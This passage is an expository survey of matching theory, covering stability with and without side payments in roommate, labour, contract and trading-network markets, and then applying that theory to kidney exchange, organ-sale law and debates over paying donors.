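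Payments can also destroy stability. Suppose there are three people. A and B value each other at 2 and C at 1, and C values either of them at 3. Without payments, A and B live together, because each is the other's favourite. With payments, every pair has 4 to divide. C can offer A 1.5 to move, which gives A 2.5 and C 1.5. B is now alone and can offer C a better deal. Whichever pair forms, the person left out can always do the same to one of its members. A stable outcome would have to give every pair a combined payoff of at least 4, which requires at least 6 across the three people, but only one pair can form and it produces 4.

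A fixed rule for sharing can prevent this kind of bidding. *The Roommate Problem Is More Stable Than You Think* (Chiappori, Galichon and Salanié, 2014) gives an example in which persons 1 and 2 produce 6 together, 1 and 3 produce 8, and 2 and 3 produce 5. If they can bargain over shares, the core is empty, because giving every pair at least what it could produce together requires a total of 9.5, and only 8 is available. If every pair must split equally, 1 and 3 stay together, because neither can get more than 4 with anyone else. In larger groups with equal splits, the most productive pair forms first, then the most productive pair among the people left, and so on, until no two people would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

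### Odd cycles with and without payments

In both models, the obstacle to stability is an odd number of people arranged in a circle, but the circles have different causes.

Without payments, the circles come from rankings. Tan (1991) showed how to arrange any group into a stable partition, a set of cycles in which each person likes the next person at least as much as the previous one, and no two people prefer each other to the previous person in their cycles. Two roommates form a cycle of length two, and someone who lives alone forms a cycle of length one. In Gale and Shapley's example, A, B and C form a cycle of three and D is alone. One can think of people in a longer cycle as spending half their time with each neighbour.

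*Structural and Algorithmic Results for Stable Cycles and Partitions* (2024) sets out Tan's main results for strict rankings. Every roommate problem has a stable partition, and any even cycle longer than two can be split into pairs. All stable partitions of a problem contain the same odd cycles. A stable matching exists if and only if there is no odd cycle of three or more people. Two-sided markets always have a stable matching, as *A characterization of absorbing sets in coalition formation games* (2020) explains, because their cycles alternate between the two sides and so have even length. For other groups, Garrido-Lucero and Laraki credit Robert Irving with an efficient procedure that either finds a stable matching or shows that there is none.

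When partners can pay each other, only total output matters. Chiappori and colleagues suppose that people can divide their time between partners. They prove that at least one schedule with the highest total output uses only full-time and half-time partnerships, and that a stable outcome exists exactly when full-time partnerships alone can match that output. This is the Bondareva–Shapley comparison, except that pairs are the only coalitions to check, as in two-sided matching.

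The two tests can disagree in either direction:

| Example | Odd cycle of three without payments? | Best full-time total | Best total with half-time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gale and Shapley's circle, d = 1 | Yes | 4 | 4.5 |
| Gale and Shapley's circle, d = 2 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| C values A and B at 3 | No | 4 | 6 |
| Surpluses of 6, 8 and 5 (split equally if payments are banned) | No | 8 | 9.5 |

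Only the first example is unstable in both models. Payments create stability in the second and destroy it in the third and fourth.

Aziz and Csáji (2026) note in *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* that even when the core is empty with payments allowed, every group can still get at least two thirds of what it could earn on its own. In the third example, each person would get 4/3, so A and B would each have to pay 2/3 to C, who has no roommate. *The General Graph Matching Game* (2021) notes that in longer odd cycles, everyone who has a partner may have to pay the one person who does not. People who negotiate only with their own partners are unlikely to arrange such payments.

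### Why large groups are more stable

Chiappori and colleagues show that the problem becomes less serious in large populations if people can pay each other. In their example with surpluses of 6, 8 and 5, suppose there are two identical people of each type. They can form three pairs, one of types 1 and 2, one of types 1 and 3, and one of types 2 and 3. If each person of type 1 gets 4.5, each of type 2 gets 1.5 and each of type 3 gets 3.5, every pair divides exactly what it produces. This outcome is stable unless two people of the same type could produce more together than their combined payoffs. Even then, a stable outcome would exist, though possibly with different pairs.

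Doubling the population turns each half-time partnership into a full-time one. In general, a stable outcome exists whenever there is an even number of people of every type. If some types have an odd number of people, a planner can restore stability by paying at most one person of each type to leave the market. The total cost is at most the number of types multiplied by the largest surplus any pair can produce. With ten types and a largest surplus of 8, this is at most 80, or 0.80 per person in a population of 100 and 0.0008 per person in a population of 100,000.

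The planner still has to fund the compensation, and Chiappori and colleagues warn that taxing only people with partners could make some of them prefer to leave and collect it. The result also depends on each person having a close substitute in the market (*On Human Capital and Team Stability*, 2021). An empty core in a three-person example is therefore weak evidence that a labour market with thousands of similar workers is unstable, but it could matter a great deal to three founders deciding who will start a company together.

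Doubling can also help without payments. If Gale and Shapley's circle has two each of A, B and C, one A can live with a B, the other B with a C, and the other C with the other A. One person of each type gets their first choice and the other gets their second. The A who has a C would prefer a B, but one B has a C, whom they prefer, and the other already has an identical A, so neither would gain by switching. With payments, identical people could not end up with different payoffs, because the worse-off one could offer the other's partner a better deal. Chiappori and colleagues left open how useful doubling is in general when payments are impossible.

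### Hiring several workers

When a firm hires a team, a worker's value may depend on who else is in it. Kelso and Crawford (1982) proved that, when wages are negotiable, a stable outcome exists if workers are gross substitutes for every firm. Gross substitutes means that a rise in some workers' wages never makes a firm withdraw an offer from a worker whose wage has not risen. Firms can reach a stable outcome through a version of deferred acceptance in which they raise their wage offers to workers who turn them down.

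The condition fails if a firm needs two workers together. *Firm-worker hypergraphs* (Huang, 2022) describes a market with two workers who care only about wages. Firm 1 earns 6 from employing both and nothing from employing just one. Firm 2 wants only one worker and earns 4 from either. If both wages are 2.9, firm 1 wants both workers. If one wage rises to 3.5, the team costs 6.4, so firm 1 drops both, including the worker whose wage did not change.

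This market has no stable outcome. If firm 1 hires both workers, it can pay them at most 6 in total, so at least one earns 3 or less, and firm 2 can hire that worker away for 3.5. Firm 1 then has no use for the other worker, who competes for the job at firm 2 and drives its wage below 3, so firm 1 can afford both workers again. The part-time test gives the same answer. If firm 1 employs the team for half the week and firm 2 employs each worker for half the week, the market produces 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, more than the 6 from the best full-time arrangement. For a stable outcome to exist, firm 1's team would have to be worth at least 8, enough to pay each worker 4.

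A version without wage bargaining is also unstable if worker 1 prefers firm 1, worker 2 prefers firm 2, and firm 2 prefers worker 1. If firm 1 hires both, worker 2 leaves for firm 2. Firm 1 then drops worker 1, firm 2 hires worker 1 in place of worker 2, and both workers are again willing to join firm 1. But if both firms must pay a wage of 2.5 and the workers care only about pay, firm 1 can keep both, because firm 2 would like to hire one of them but cannot offer more. As with the roommates, bargaining over money can make an otherwise stable arrangement unstable.

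Huang traces both failures to an odd cycle. Firm 1's team links the two workers to each other, and firm 2 could hire either of them, which makes a triangle. He proves that a stable outcome exists in both models if the possible teams contain no odd cycle in which each team includes exactly two of the cycle's members. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it depends only on which teams the firms would consider, so a modeller can check it before deciding whether to allow payments.

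Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2022) show in *Matching with Transfers under Distributional Constraints* that hiring quotas can also rule out a stable outcome, even if each worker's value to a firm does not depend on the other workers. For instance, suppose firm 1 values each worker at 3 but safety rules require it to hire at least two, while firm 2 values each worker at 4 but has a permit for only one. This market is equivalent to Huang's. They also find that a stable outcome exists under any quotas if there is only one firm, because no rival can bid for part of the team.

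A condition imposed on each firm separately cannot be much weaker than gross substitutes. Huang cites Gul and Stacchetti (1999) for markets with payments and Hatfield and Kojima (2008) for markets without them. In both kinds of market, a condition on individual preferences that guarantees stability and allows firms that want only one worker must exclude complementarities, where one worker makes another more valuable.

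Stable outcomes can exist despite complementarities if the market as a whole meets certain conditions. Huang (2025), in *Matching to two sides*, studies people who deal with two rival sides, such as customers of competing delivery platforms. A stable outcome exists, with or without payments, if contracts on the same side are complements and contracts on opposite sides are substitutes. Huang also cites Azevedo and Hatfield (2018), among others, for the finding that markets with many participants have approximate solutions despite complementarities.

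Doubling the market with firms 1 and 2 shows why size helps. One copy of firm 1 can hire a team, the other copy can close, and each copy of firm 2 can hire one of the remaining workers. If every worker earns 3, the open copy of firm 1 breaks even, both copies of firm 2 make 1, and nobody can offer a better deal. The indivisible team matters less because the larger market can divide its workers equally between the two kinds of firm. A town with only one hospital would not get this benefit, even if it had many nurses.

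### Contracts and salaries

Jobs differ in hours, duties and location as well as pay. In the model of matching with contracts, which Hatfield and Milgrom published in 2005, each contract names a worker, a firm and all the terms of the job. An earlier version, Milgrom (2003), *Matching with Contracts*, describes how the model includes two older ones as special cases. If each worker and firm have only one possible contract between them, the result is Gale and Shapley's model of matching without payments. If their possible contracts differ only in the wage, the result is Kelso and Crawford's model of a labour market, where pay moves in fixed steps, such as whole cents.

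Contracts are substitutes for a firm if it never takes up a contract it had rejected just because more contracts become available. Garrido-Lucero and Laraki report that stable outcomes exist and form a lattice under this condition. If the modeller starts from a firm's choices instead of a ranking, they must also assume that removing a contract the firm rejects does not change what it chooses.

Echenique (2012), in *Contracts versus Salaries in Matching*, proved that when firms regard contracts as substitutes, bargaining over contracts is equivalent to bargaining over wages. Suppose a hospital can offer a doctor contract x or contract y, and chooses x when only these two are available. By the substitutes condition, it then rejects y whenever x is available, whoever else applies. The hospital's ranking of one doctor's contracts therefore does not depend on which other doctors apply.

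We can then discard any contract that is worse for both the doctor and the hospital than another they could sign. Among the remaining contracts, any that is better for the doctor is worse for the hospital. If the doctor prefers day shifts with research time to ordinary day shifts, and ordinary day shifts to night shifts, the hospital must rank them in the opposite order. We can label night shifts as a salary of 1, ordinary day shifts as 2 and day shifts with research time as 3.

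These labels do not make utility transferable. Moving from 1 to 2 might hurt the hospital a lot and help the doctor only a little, and moving from 2 to 3 might do the reverse. A modeller can use Echenique's result to apply theorems about wage bargaining that depend only on rankings, but cannot use it to add up the surplus or assume that the stable matching maximises it.

*Contracts versus salaries in matching* (Schlegel, 2015) proves that the equivalence also holds under conditions weaker than substitutes, and these conditions cover the assignment of US Army cadets to branches. *On the correspondence of contracts to salaries in (many-to-many) matching* (Kominers, 2012) extends the equivalence to workers with several employers, provided that a single contract covers everything between a given worker and firm. The single-contract requirement is essentially necessary. If a consultant could sign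 separate contracts with one client for advice and for training, a single salary could not represent both.

*Contracts are not salaries in the hidden-substitutes domain* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2019) shows that the equivalence can fail for preferences that occur in many college admissions markets. A market with salaries that meets Kelso and Crawford's condition has a stable matching that is best for every worker. These college markets always have a stable matching, but may not have one that is best for every student, so no set of salaries can reproduce them.

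### Trading networks without negotiable prices

In a supply network, most firms are both buyers and sellers. The standard condition for such firms is full substitutability, which means that a firm treats its possible purchases as substitutes for each other, and does the same with its possible sales, but treats purchases and sales as complements. For example, a bakery with more orders for bread wants more flour, but a new flour supplier does not make it more willing to buy from the old one.

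Michael Ostrovsky showed in 2008 that if goods flow in only one direction, from raw materials to consumers, full substitutability guarantees a stable outcome even without payments. Hatfield and Kominers (2012) showed that a stable outcome may not exist if the network contains a cycle. Fleiner, Jankó and colleagues (2015) give an example with four contracts in *Trading Networks with Bilateral Contracts*, though a version with three is enough.

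Suppose a mine can dig coal only if it has steel for its tunnels, and a mill needs the coal to make a batch of steel. The steel is worth 3 to the mine and 5 to a shipyard. Digging the coal costs the mine 1, and making the steel costs the mill 1. Regulators fix the price of coal at 2. They fix the price of steel at 3.5 for the mine and 4 for the shipyard.

| Trades | Mine | Mill | Shipyard |
|---|---|---|---|
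| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coal to mill, steel to mine | 3 − 1 − 3.5 + 2 = 0.5 | 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Coal to mill, steel to shipyard | Cannot dig coal | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, if coal arrives | 5 − 4 = 1, if steel arrives |

When nobody is trading, the mine and the mill would both gain by exchanging coal and steel. Once they do, the mill prefers to keep buying coal but sell its steel to the shipyard instead. The mine then has no steel and stops digging, so the mill has no coal and all trade ends.

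In a network, firms that sign new contracts may keep their old ones with outsiders, so stability is a stricter test than the core. The exchange between the mine and the mill is in the core because the mill and the shipyard can produce nothing by themselves, but it is not stable because the mill can sign with the shipyard while keeping its contract with the mine.

*Complexity of Stability in Trading Networks* (Fleiner, Jankó and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a trading network without payments has a stable outcome is NP-hard. This means no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Even checking whether a given outcome is stable is hard.

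They recommend a weaker test, trail stability, which at least one outcome always passes if contracts are fully substitutable. The test covers only deviations that firms can make one offer at a time. A firm offers a contract to another, which either accepts it or holds it while making an offer to a third, and so on. In the example, only the outcome without trade is trail-stable. The mill will not promise steel before it has coal, and the mine will not promise coal before it has steel, so neither makes the first offer. Trail stability is a plausible prediction if firms deal with their partners separately, but a trail-stable outcome can miss gains that two firms could secure by signing two contracts at once.

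### How prices restore stability

If the firms can negotiate prices, the mine can match the shipyard's best offer. Suppose steel sells for 5 and coal for 3.5. The shipyard gains nothing by buying steel at 5, and the mill has no reason to sell it for less. The mine pays more for steel than it is worth to the mine, but recovers the loss through the higher price of coal. The mine gains 3 − 1 − 5 + 3.5 = 0.5, and the mill gains 5 − 3.5 − 1 = 0.5. None of the three firms can find a better deal.

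Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *Stability and Competitive Equilibrium in Trading Networks*, proved that full substitutability guarantees a stable outcome in any network, with or without cycles, if utility is quasilinear and prices can take any value. These stable outcomes are also efficient, belong to the core and correspond to competitive equilibria, where everyone trades as they wish at the going prices. They also showed that the guarantee fails for any broader class of preferences that includes all the fully substitutable ones.

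Stability is also easier to check in trading networks with transferable utility. *Chain stability in trading networks* (Kominers, Hatfield and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under full substitutability, it is enough to rule out deviations along a chain of contracts, where the buyer in one contract is the seller in the next. In one-to-one matching, it is similarly enough to rule out deviations by pairs.

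### Taxes and other frictions

The mine's solution requires large payments in both directions, so anything that takes a share of each payment can undo it. Suppose a sales tax takes 20% of what every buyer pays. To outbid the shipyard, the mine must still pay 5 for steel, of which the mill receives 4. After its costs, the mill can afford at most 3 for coal, and the mine receives only 2.4 of that. The mine would end up with 3 − 1 − 5 + 2.4 = −0.6, so it will not trade. Raising the steel price would not help, because it would also raise the tax.

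No outcome is now stable. If nobody trades, the mine and the mill could agree on free coal and a steel price of 1.5, which would give the mine 0.5 and the mill 0.2 after tax. But the shipyard would then outbid the mine. A competitive equilibrium with no trade still exists. If steel costs 5 and coal 3.5, none of the three firms wants to buy or sell. A tax of 10% would leave enough of each payment for the exchange to continue.

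Fleiner, Jagadeesan, Jankó and Teytelboym (2019) showed that when there are frictions such as sales taxes or bargaining costs, competitive equilibria need not be stable, and stable outcomes may not exist. One equilibrium can also be better for everyone than another. Under full substitutability, competitive equilibria still exist and are essentially equivalent to trail-stable outcomes. A modeller who adds a tax to such a network can therefore still predict prices and trades, but can no longer rule out that a group of firms would gain by making other arrangements.

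*The Structure of Equilibria in Trading Networks with Frictions* (2018) points out that several definitions of full substitutability are equivalent when utility is quasilinear, but that the choice between them matters when there are frictions.

### Income effects and the equilibrium existence duality

Income effects also make utility non-transferable, but they are less of an obstacle to the existence of equilibrium. Fleiner, Jagadeesan, Jankó and Teytelboym found that without frictions, competitive equilibria are stable and in the core even if people's choices depend on their wealth. *The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (Baldwin, Edhan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in markets for indivisible goods, such as houses, whether an equilibrium is certain to exist depends on how people substitute between goods, not on income effects.

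In their example, Martine owns a house and may sell it to buy either a spartan or a luxurious one. To add numbers, suppose her utility is the quality of her house times the money she has left. Her current house has quality 1, and she has 100 in cash. The spartan house has quality 2 and costs 100, and the luxurious one has quality 3 and costs 300.

| Sale price of her house | Utility from the spartan house | Utility from the luxurious house |
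|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 × 400 = 800 | 3 × 200 = 600 |
| 800 | 2 × 800 = 1,600 | 3 × 600 = 1,800 |

When the price of her current house rises, Martine stops wanting the spartan one, so the two houses are not gross substitutes for her, and Kelso and Crawford's condition appears to fail. Her demand changes only because she has become richer. To reach a fixed utility of 600, she would need 300 in cash with the spartan house or 200 with the luxurious one. The luxurious house would save her 100 in cash but cost 200 more to buy, so she would choose the spartan one whatever her current house sold for. Martine's houses are therefore net substitutes, meaning that with utility held fixed, a rise in the price of one never reduces demand for another.

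Holding each person's utility fixed at a chosen level turns the market into one with transferable utility. For each person and each bundle of goods, we calculate how much money the person would need to reach that level, and treat a bundle that requires less money as worth more by the same amount. Baldwin and colleagues call this a Hicksian economy, and there is one for every list of utility levels. Their duality theorem is that the original market has an equilibrium for every way of distributing the goods and money if and only if every Hicksian economy has an equilibrium.

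To prove that equilibria in the Hicksian economies are enough, they proceed roughly as follows:

1. Choose a utility level for each person and find the equilibria of the corresponding Hicksian economy.
2. Compare what each person would spend there with what that person can actually afford.
3. Raise the utility level of anyone who would spend too little, and lower it for anyone who would spend too much.
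4. Use a fixed-point theorem to show that for some list of utility levels, everyone spends exactly what they have. The prices and purchases are then an equilibrium of the original market.

Existence results for transferable utility therefore carry over to markets with income effects, once the modeller restates them in terms of net substitutes. For example, if each person wants at most one house, every Hicksian economy is an assignment game, so an equilibrium exists whatever the income effects. If people may want several different goods but at most one unit of each, net substitutability is enough for an equilibrium to exist. This condition is weaker than gross substitutability, and the two coincide when utility is quasilinear.

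The theorem assumes that people always need some money, so nobody would spend their last unit on a house. If people can do without money but cannot borrow, an equilibrium may not exist even when each person wants only one good, although trading lotteries over the goods can restore it. With income effects, the efficient allocation can also depend on how wealth is distributed, as it did for Ana and Ben's choice of flat, so the TU model is not a reliable guide to who gets which house, despite the duality.

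## Allocating kidneys among patients when payment is forbidden

A person whose kidneys fail needs a transplant or regular dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. Healthy people can live with one kidney, so a relative or friend may offer to donate one, but the patient's body may reject it. Kidney exchange lets patients in this position trade donors. If a donor with blood type A wants to help a patient with type B, and a type B donor wants to help a type A patient, each donor can give a kidney to the other's patient.

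Modellers need an NTU game for kidney exchange because the law forbids patients to pay for better terms. A legislature could change that law, but an NTU game might still be needed, because there may be no sum of money that would make up for going without a kidney.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime to transfer a human organ for "valuable consideration". *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023), the current text in the U.S. Code, sets a maximum penalty of a $50,000 fine and five years in prison. Donors can still recover lost wages and the cost of travel and housing.

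A donor in an exchange gets a kidney for someone else in return. In *Legality of Alternative Organ Donation Practices Under 42 U.S.C. § 274e*, the US Department of Justice (2007) concluded that this was legal because nobody buys or sells a kidney and people do not readily measure such a benefit in money. In December 2007, Congress added an explicit exemption for two or more incompatible pairs who trade under a single agreement, but side payments of money or anything else of value remain illegal.

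Other countries have similar rules. A 2010 European Union directive requires organ donation to be voluntary and unpaid, apart from compensation for expenses and lost income. Britain and India also ban commercial dealing in organs. Iran, the main exception, allows payment for kidneys.

Repealing these laws would not by itself make utility transferable. Condition T3 for quasilinear utility requires that, for any change of outcome, some sum of money would make up for it. Money could compensate donors, who face only a small risk, since people accept small risks for money when they take dangerous jobs. A patient might also accept money in return for a slightly worse match, but a patient who expects to die without a transplant may refuse to give one up for any sum.

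### Top trading cycles

The theory began with houses. In 1974, Shapley and Scarf considered people who each own one house, rank all the houses and have no money. They proved that the core is non-empty by showing that the game meets Scarf's balancedness condition. David Gale found a simpler proof, a procedure called top trading cycles. Biró, Klijn and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets*, apply it to patients who each bring a donor:

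1. Each patient points to the pair whose donor they like best among those still in the market. A patient with no compatible donor left points to their own pair.
2. At least one cycle must form, because there are finitely many pairs and everyone points to one of them. Each patient in a cycle gets the donor they point to.
3. Those pairs leave, and the rest start again from step 1.

Suppose there are four pairs, and no donor can give to their own patient. The table lists the donors each patient can accept.

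| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | Donor 2 | Donor 3 | – |
| Patient 2 | Donor 3 | Donor 1 | – |
| Patient 3 | Donor 1 | Donor 2 | Donor 4 |
| Patient 4 | Donor 1 | Donor 3 | – |

In the first round, patient 1 points to pair 2, patient 2 to pair 3 and patient 3 to pair 1. This is a cycle, so all three get their first choice. Patient 4 also points to pair 1, but nobody points to pair 4. In the second round, only pair 4 is left, so patient 4 gets no kidney.

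Roth and Postlewaite showed in 1977 that when all rankings are strict, this result is the only outcome in the strong core. No coalition can block it, because the members who traded in the earliest round already have donors at least as good as any in the coalition. They cannot gain, and they avoid losing only by keeping the same donors. The same then applies to the members who traded in each later round. Any other outcome breaks at least one cycle, and the pairs in the earliest broken cycle could restore it, making at least one of them better off and none worse off.

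The weak core can be larger. In the example, it also contains a four-way exchange in which patients 1 and 2 keep their first choices, patient 3 gets donor 4 and patient 4 gets donor 1. Only patient 3 could gain from a change, and would need help from patients 1 and 2, who already have their first choices. The strong core excludes this exchange because they could help patient 3 without becoming worse off. A programme that requires a strong-core outcome would therefore do three transplants here instead of four.

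We can describe the three-way exchange with prices, even without money. Suppose donors 1, 2 and 3 each have a price of 2, donor 4 has a price of 1, and each patient can spend the price of their own donor. Patients 1, 2 and 3 can then afford their favourite donors, but patient 4 cannot afford donor 1 or donor 3. These prices only record the order in which the pairs trade, so nobody can save them or use them to compensate anyone.

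Roth proved in 1982 that patients cannot gain by misreporting their rankings. A patient's ranking does not affect the cycles that form before the patient's own. Anyone who points to the patient, directly or through others, keeps doing so until the patient trades. Patients therefore lose nothing by asking for their favourite kidneys first.

If patients are indifferent between some donors, the strong core may be empty, as it was in the vote with an indifferent voter. The weak core is never empty, however. *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* (2025) shows that top trading cycles will find an outcome in the weak core no matter how one breaks the ties.

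Most programmes try to maximise the number and quality of transplants instead. Biró and colleagues point out that this can penalise a patient for finding another donor. Suppose pairs 1, 2 and 3 trade in a cycle that gives patient 3 their favourite, donor 1. Patient 3 then finds a second donor, who can give to patient 4. The programme can now arrange four transplants through two swaps, so it gives patient 3 the less suitable donor 4. Under top trading cycles with strict rankings, bringing a more attractive donor never leaves a patient worse off.

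### Adding the waiting list

Many kidneys come from deceased donors and go to patients on a waiting list. *Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2004) extended top trading cycles to include these kidneys. A patient cannot point to a particular one, because nobody knows which will become available or when. Instead, a patient can choose an option called w, in which their donor gives a kidney to someone on the list and the patient gets high priority there in return. This option is a lottery, which each patient ranks among the available donors.

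If the patients' choices form a cycle, those pairs trade as before. If there is no cycle, the choices form chains that end at w. Suppose patient 4 chooses w and patient 5 wants donor 4's kidney. Patient 5 then gets that kidney, patient 4 gets priority on the waiting list, and donor 5 gives a kidney to someone on the list. Chains can overlap, so the programme needs a rule for choosing between them. Some rules preserve the incentive to report truthfully, but always choosing the longest chain does not.

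These trades can harm type O patients who have no donor. Type O patients can receive only type O kidneys, but type O donors can usually give directly to their own patients, so few of them give to the list. If patients with priority take type O kidneys from the list, type O patients without a donor wait longer. Checking the core would not reveal this harm, because patients without a donor have nothing to trade and so cannot block an allocation. The Department of Justice approved these trades, but the later exemption covers only trades between pairs, so their legal basis is weaker.

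### Priority in place of price

When Roth, Sönmez and Ünver helped to set up a programme in New England, their medical colleagues expected to begin with swaps between two patient-donor pairs. All the operations in an exchange must happen at the same time, because a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney, so even a two-pair swap needs four surgical teams. The economists doubted that a contract to donate later would be legally binding, given the ban on organ sales. The ban may therefore also help to keep exchanges small.

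American surgeons told Roth, Sönmez and Ünver that patients should be roughly indifferent between compatible kidneys from healthy living donors, because these transplants survive about equally well. Many European doctors thought that a closer tissue match improved survival. *Pairwise kidney exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2005) adopts the American view. In its model, a kidney is either compatible or not, and only swaps between two patient-donor pairs are possible.

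Under these assumptions, every efficient set of swaps treats the same number of patients. A programme can therefore decide who gets a kidney without reducing how many do. The priority mechanism does this as follows:

1. Put the patients in order of priority, for example with those who are hardest to match at the top.
2. Select the first patient for whom a swap is possible.
3. Go down the list, adding each patient who can receive a kidney without displacing anyone already selected.

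Suppose pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but pairs 1 and 3 cannot swap with each other. Either swap gives two patients kidneys, and priority determines whether patient 1 or patient 3 receives one. Roth and colleagues also describe a lottery that makes patients' chances as equal as possible, here ½ each for patients 1 and 3.

With payments, patients 1 and 3 would bid against each other for the swap. If a transplant is worth 100 to each patient, the only payoffs in the core are (0, 200, 0). Patient 2 gets a kidney and a payment of 100, which is all the transplant is worth to the patient who pays. Without payments, both possible swaps are in the weak core, because patient 2 has nothing to gain by changing partners. The strong core is empty, because the patient who misses out can offer patient 2 an equally good swap.

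Patients have no reason to hide a compatible donor or refuse an acceptable kidney under the priority mechanism. Tsukamoto (2026) found that if a mechanism for these swaps is efficient and truthful and leaves no patient worse off for taking part, it closely resembles the priority mechanism.

Allocating by priority can reduce the number of transplants if exchanges can include three pairs. In an example from Roth and colleagues, patients 1 and 4 can swap donors, or patients 1, 2 and 3 can trade in a cycle. Both outcomes are efficient, but a priority list headed by patient 4 would lead to the swap, which treats two patients instead of three.

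### How a limit on cycle length removes stability

If only two-pair swaps are allowed, the four-pair example with strict rankings has no stable outcome. The pairs match Gale and Shapley's four roommates, with pair 4 ranked last by the other three. If pairs 1 and 2 swap and pairs 3 and 4 swap, all four patients get kidneys, but patients 2 and 3 would both rather swap with each other. The three-way exchange would be stable, but the two-pair limit rules it out.

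If every compatible kidney is equally good, the limit does no harm here. The two swaps give everyone a kidney, so no coalition can improve on them, even by the strong core's test. Whether stability is a problem therefore depends partly on how much match quality matters medically.

Even when three-way exchanges are allowed, the core can be empty. Biró and colleagues note that this can happen with any fixed limit on the number of pairs in an exchange, and that deciding whether the core is empty is NP-hard for limits of three or more. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus, 2025) reports that Denmark, Norway, Sweden and France allow only swaps between two pairs, while Britain allows exchanges among up to three.

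The limit also reduces the number of transplants. Roth and colleagues report that, in a database of real patients with incompatible donors, 18% could get a kidney through swaps alone and 27% could if larger exchanges were feasible.

### If patients could pay each other

The TU version of kidney exchange is called the permutation game. The value v(S) is the highest total value that the pairs in S can produce by redistributing their donors among themselves. Suppose each patient in the four-pair example values a first choice at 10, a second choice at 8, a third choice at 6 and no kidney at 0. The three-way exchange then totals 30, and the four-way exchange totals 10 + 10 + 6 + 10 = 36.

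With payments, only the four-way exchange is stable, because it has the highest total. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 could get a total of 30 on their own, so patient 4 can keep at most 6 and must pay the others at least 4. If patient 4 pays patient 3 exactly 4, the payoffs are (10, 10, 10, 6), which are in the core. The payment compensates patient 3 for receiving a less suitable kidney, so the exchange is also in the strong core.

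If cycles can have any length, the permutation game always has a non-empty core. We can prove this by treating the patients as buyers and the donors as sellers in an assignment game, even though they arrive in pairs:

1. By the duality theorem, there are payoffs uᵢ for patients and vⱼ for donors such that uᵢ + vⱼ is at least the value of donor j's kidney to patient i. All the payoffs together add up to v(N).
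2. Give each pair i the sum uᵢ + vᵢ.
3. Suppose a coalition of pairs redistributes its own donors. Each patient and donor in it appears in exactly one transplant, so the total value is at most the sum of the pairs' payoffs. The coalition therefore cannot do better by leaving.

Csáji and colleagues report that the core is also non-empty if each player controls several pairs, as a country or hospital does.

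This proof fails if cycles have a maximum length, because the patients and donors who match best may form a longer cycle. *Partitioned Matching Games for International Kidney Exchange* (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest example, three pairs who can all swap with one another. Its core is empty for the same reason as with three roommates who can pay each other.

| Exchanges allowed | Stable without payments | Stable with payments |
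|---|---|---|
| Any length | Three-way exchange (strong core); four-way exchange (weak core only) | Four-way exchange |
| Swaps only | None | Pair 1 with pair 2, pair 3 with pair 4 |
| Swaps only, without pair 4 | None | None |

In the second row, patient 1 can pay patient 2 one unit and patient 4 can pay patient 3 three units, which makes the payoffs (9, 9, 9, 5). Any two of the first three pairs then have a total of 18, which is all they could get by swapping with each other. In the two cases where payments produce a stable outcome, every patient gets a kidney, so the payments only make up for differences in quality. A TU model would be much harder to defend if it relied on paying a patient to go without a kidney.

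### What a market might look like

A larger change would be to let patients, insurers or the government buy kidneys from people who would not otherwise donate. In 2007, the economists Gary Becker and Julio Elias estimated that a living donor would require about $15,200. That total consisted of $5,000 for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, with a life valued at $5 million, $2,700 for about four weeks of lost earnings, and $7,500 for a possible reduction in quality of life.

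They calculated this price from assumptions and did not observe it in a market. Valuing a life at $10 million instead would raise the price to $20,200, and the allowance for quality of life is largely a guess. Even so, the estimate is low compared with the cost of dialysis. According to the PKD Foundation's *New legislation offers 5000 tax credit to living organ donors*, dialysis costs Medicare, the US public insurer, about $100,000 per patient per year.

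If payment were allowed, the usefulness of the NTU analysis would depend on who paid. If patients bought kidneys themselves, those who could afford one would get it by paying rather than by priority. If a public insurer bought kidneys and allocated them by medical priority, only donors would take part in a market. The modeller would then need prices to predict how many kidneys were available and an NTU model to determine who got them. If there were enough kidneys, priority rules and exchanges would matter little.

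Iran has allowed regulated payments to kidney donors since 1988. The government gives each donor a fixed award and a year of health insurance, and the patient usually pays a further sum through a patients' association. Ghods and Savaj reported in 2006 that this system had eliminated the waiting list by 1999. Critics say the list left out people who had no access to dialysis or could not pay. In a 2001 study, Javaad Zargooshi interviewed several hundred sellers, and most said they would not sell a kidney again. This evidence suggests that payment can greatly increase supply, but it doesn't show whether sellers are better off.

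### Repugnance and other objections

In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others do not want them to. Adding money can make an acceptable transaction repugnant. Many societies once accepted loans but condemned interest, and most now praise people who give a kidney but ban selling one. Roth argues that market designers should treat repugnance as a real constraint, much like a technological one. Kidney exchange avoids this constraint because it allows trade without money.

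One of the three common concerns Roth identifies about selling organs is that it treats the body as an object. This view appears in the US Senate report on the 1984 Act: "human body parts should not be viewed as commodities". People who support paying donors can reply that surgeons and hospitals already earn money from transplants. That reply weakens the case for keeping all money out of transplantation, but someone can consistently accept paying for surgery and object to paying for the organ.

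Critics also worry that payment would pressure poor people to take a risk they would otherwise refuse. Supporters of payment answer that a ban removes one of a poor person's options without making them any less poor. That defense works only if sellers understand the risks and will not regret the decision, and Zargooshi's interviews give reason to doubt this. Screening donors carefully and delaying payment would address part of the problem, because a delayed payment is less tempting to someone who urgently needs cash.

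The third concern is that one kind of payment could lead to others, such as using a kidney as security for a loan. Some critics also fear that payment would discourage unpaid donors, as Richard Titmuss argued about blood in 1970. A fixed public reward would limit the spread to other kinds of payment but might still discourage unpaid donors.

### US proposals to help or reward donors

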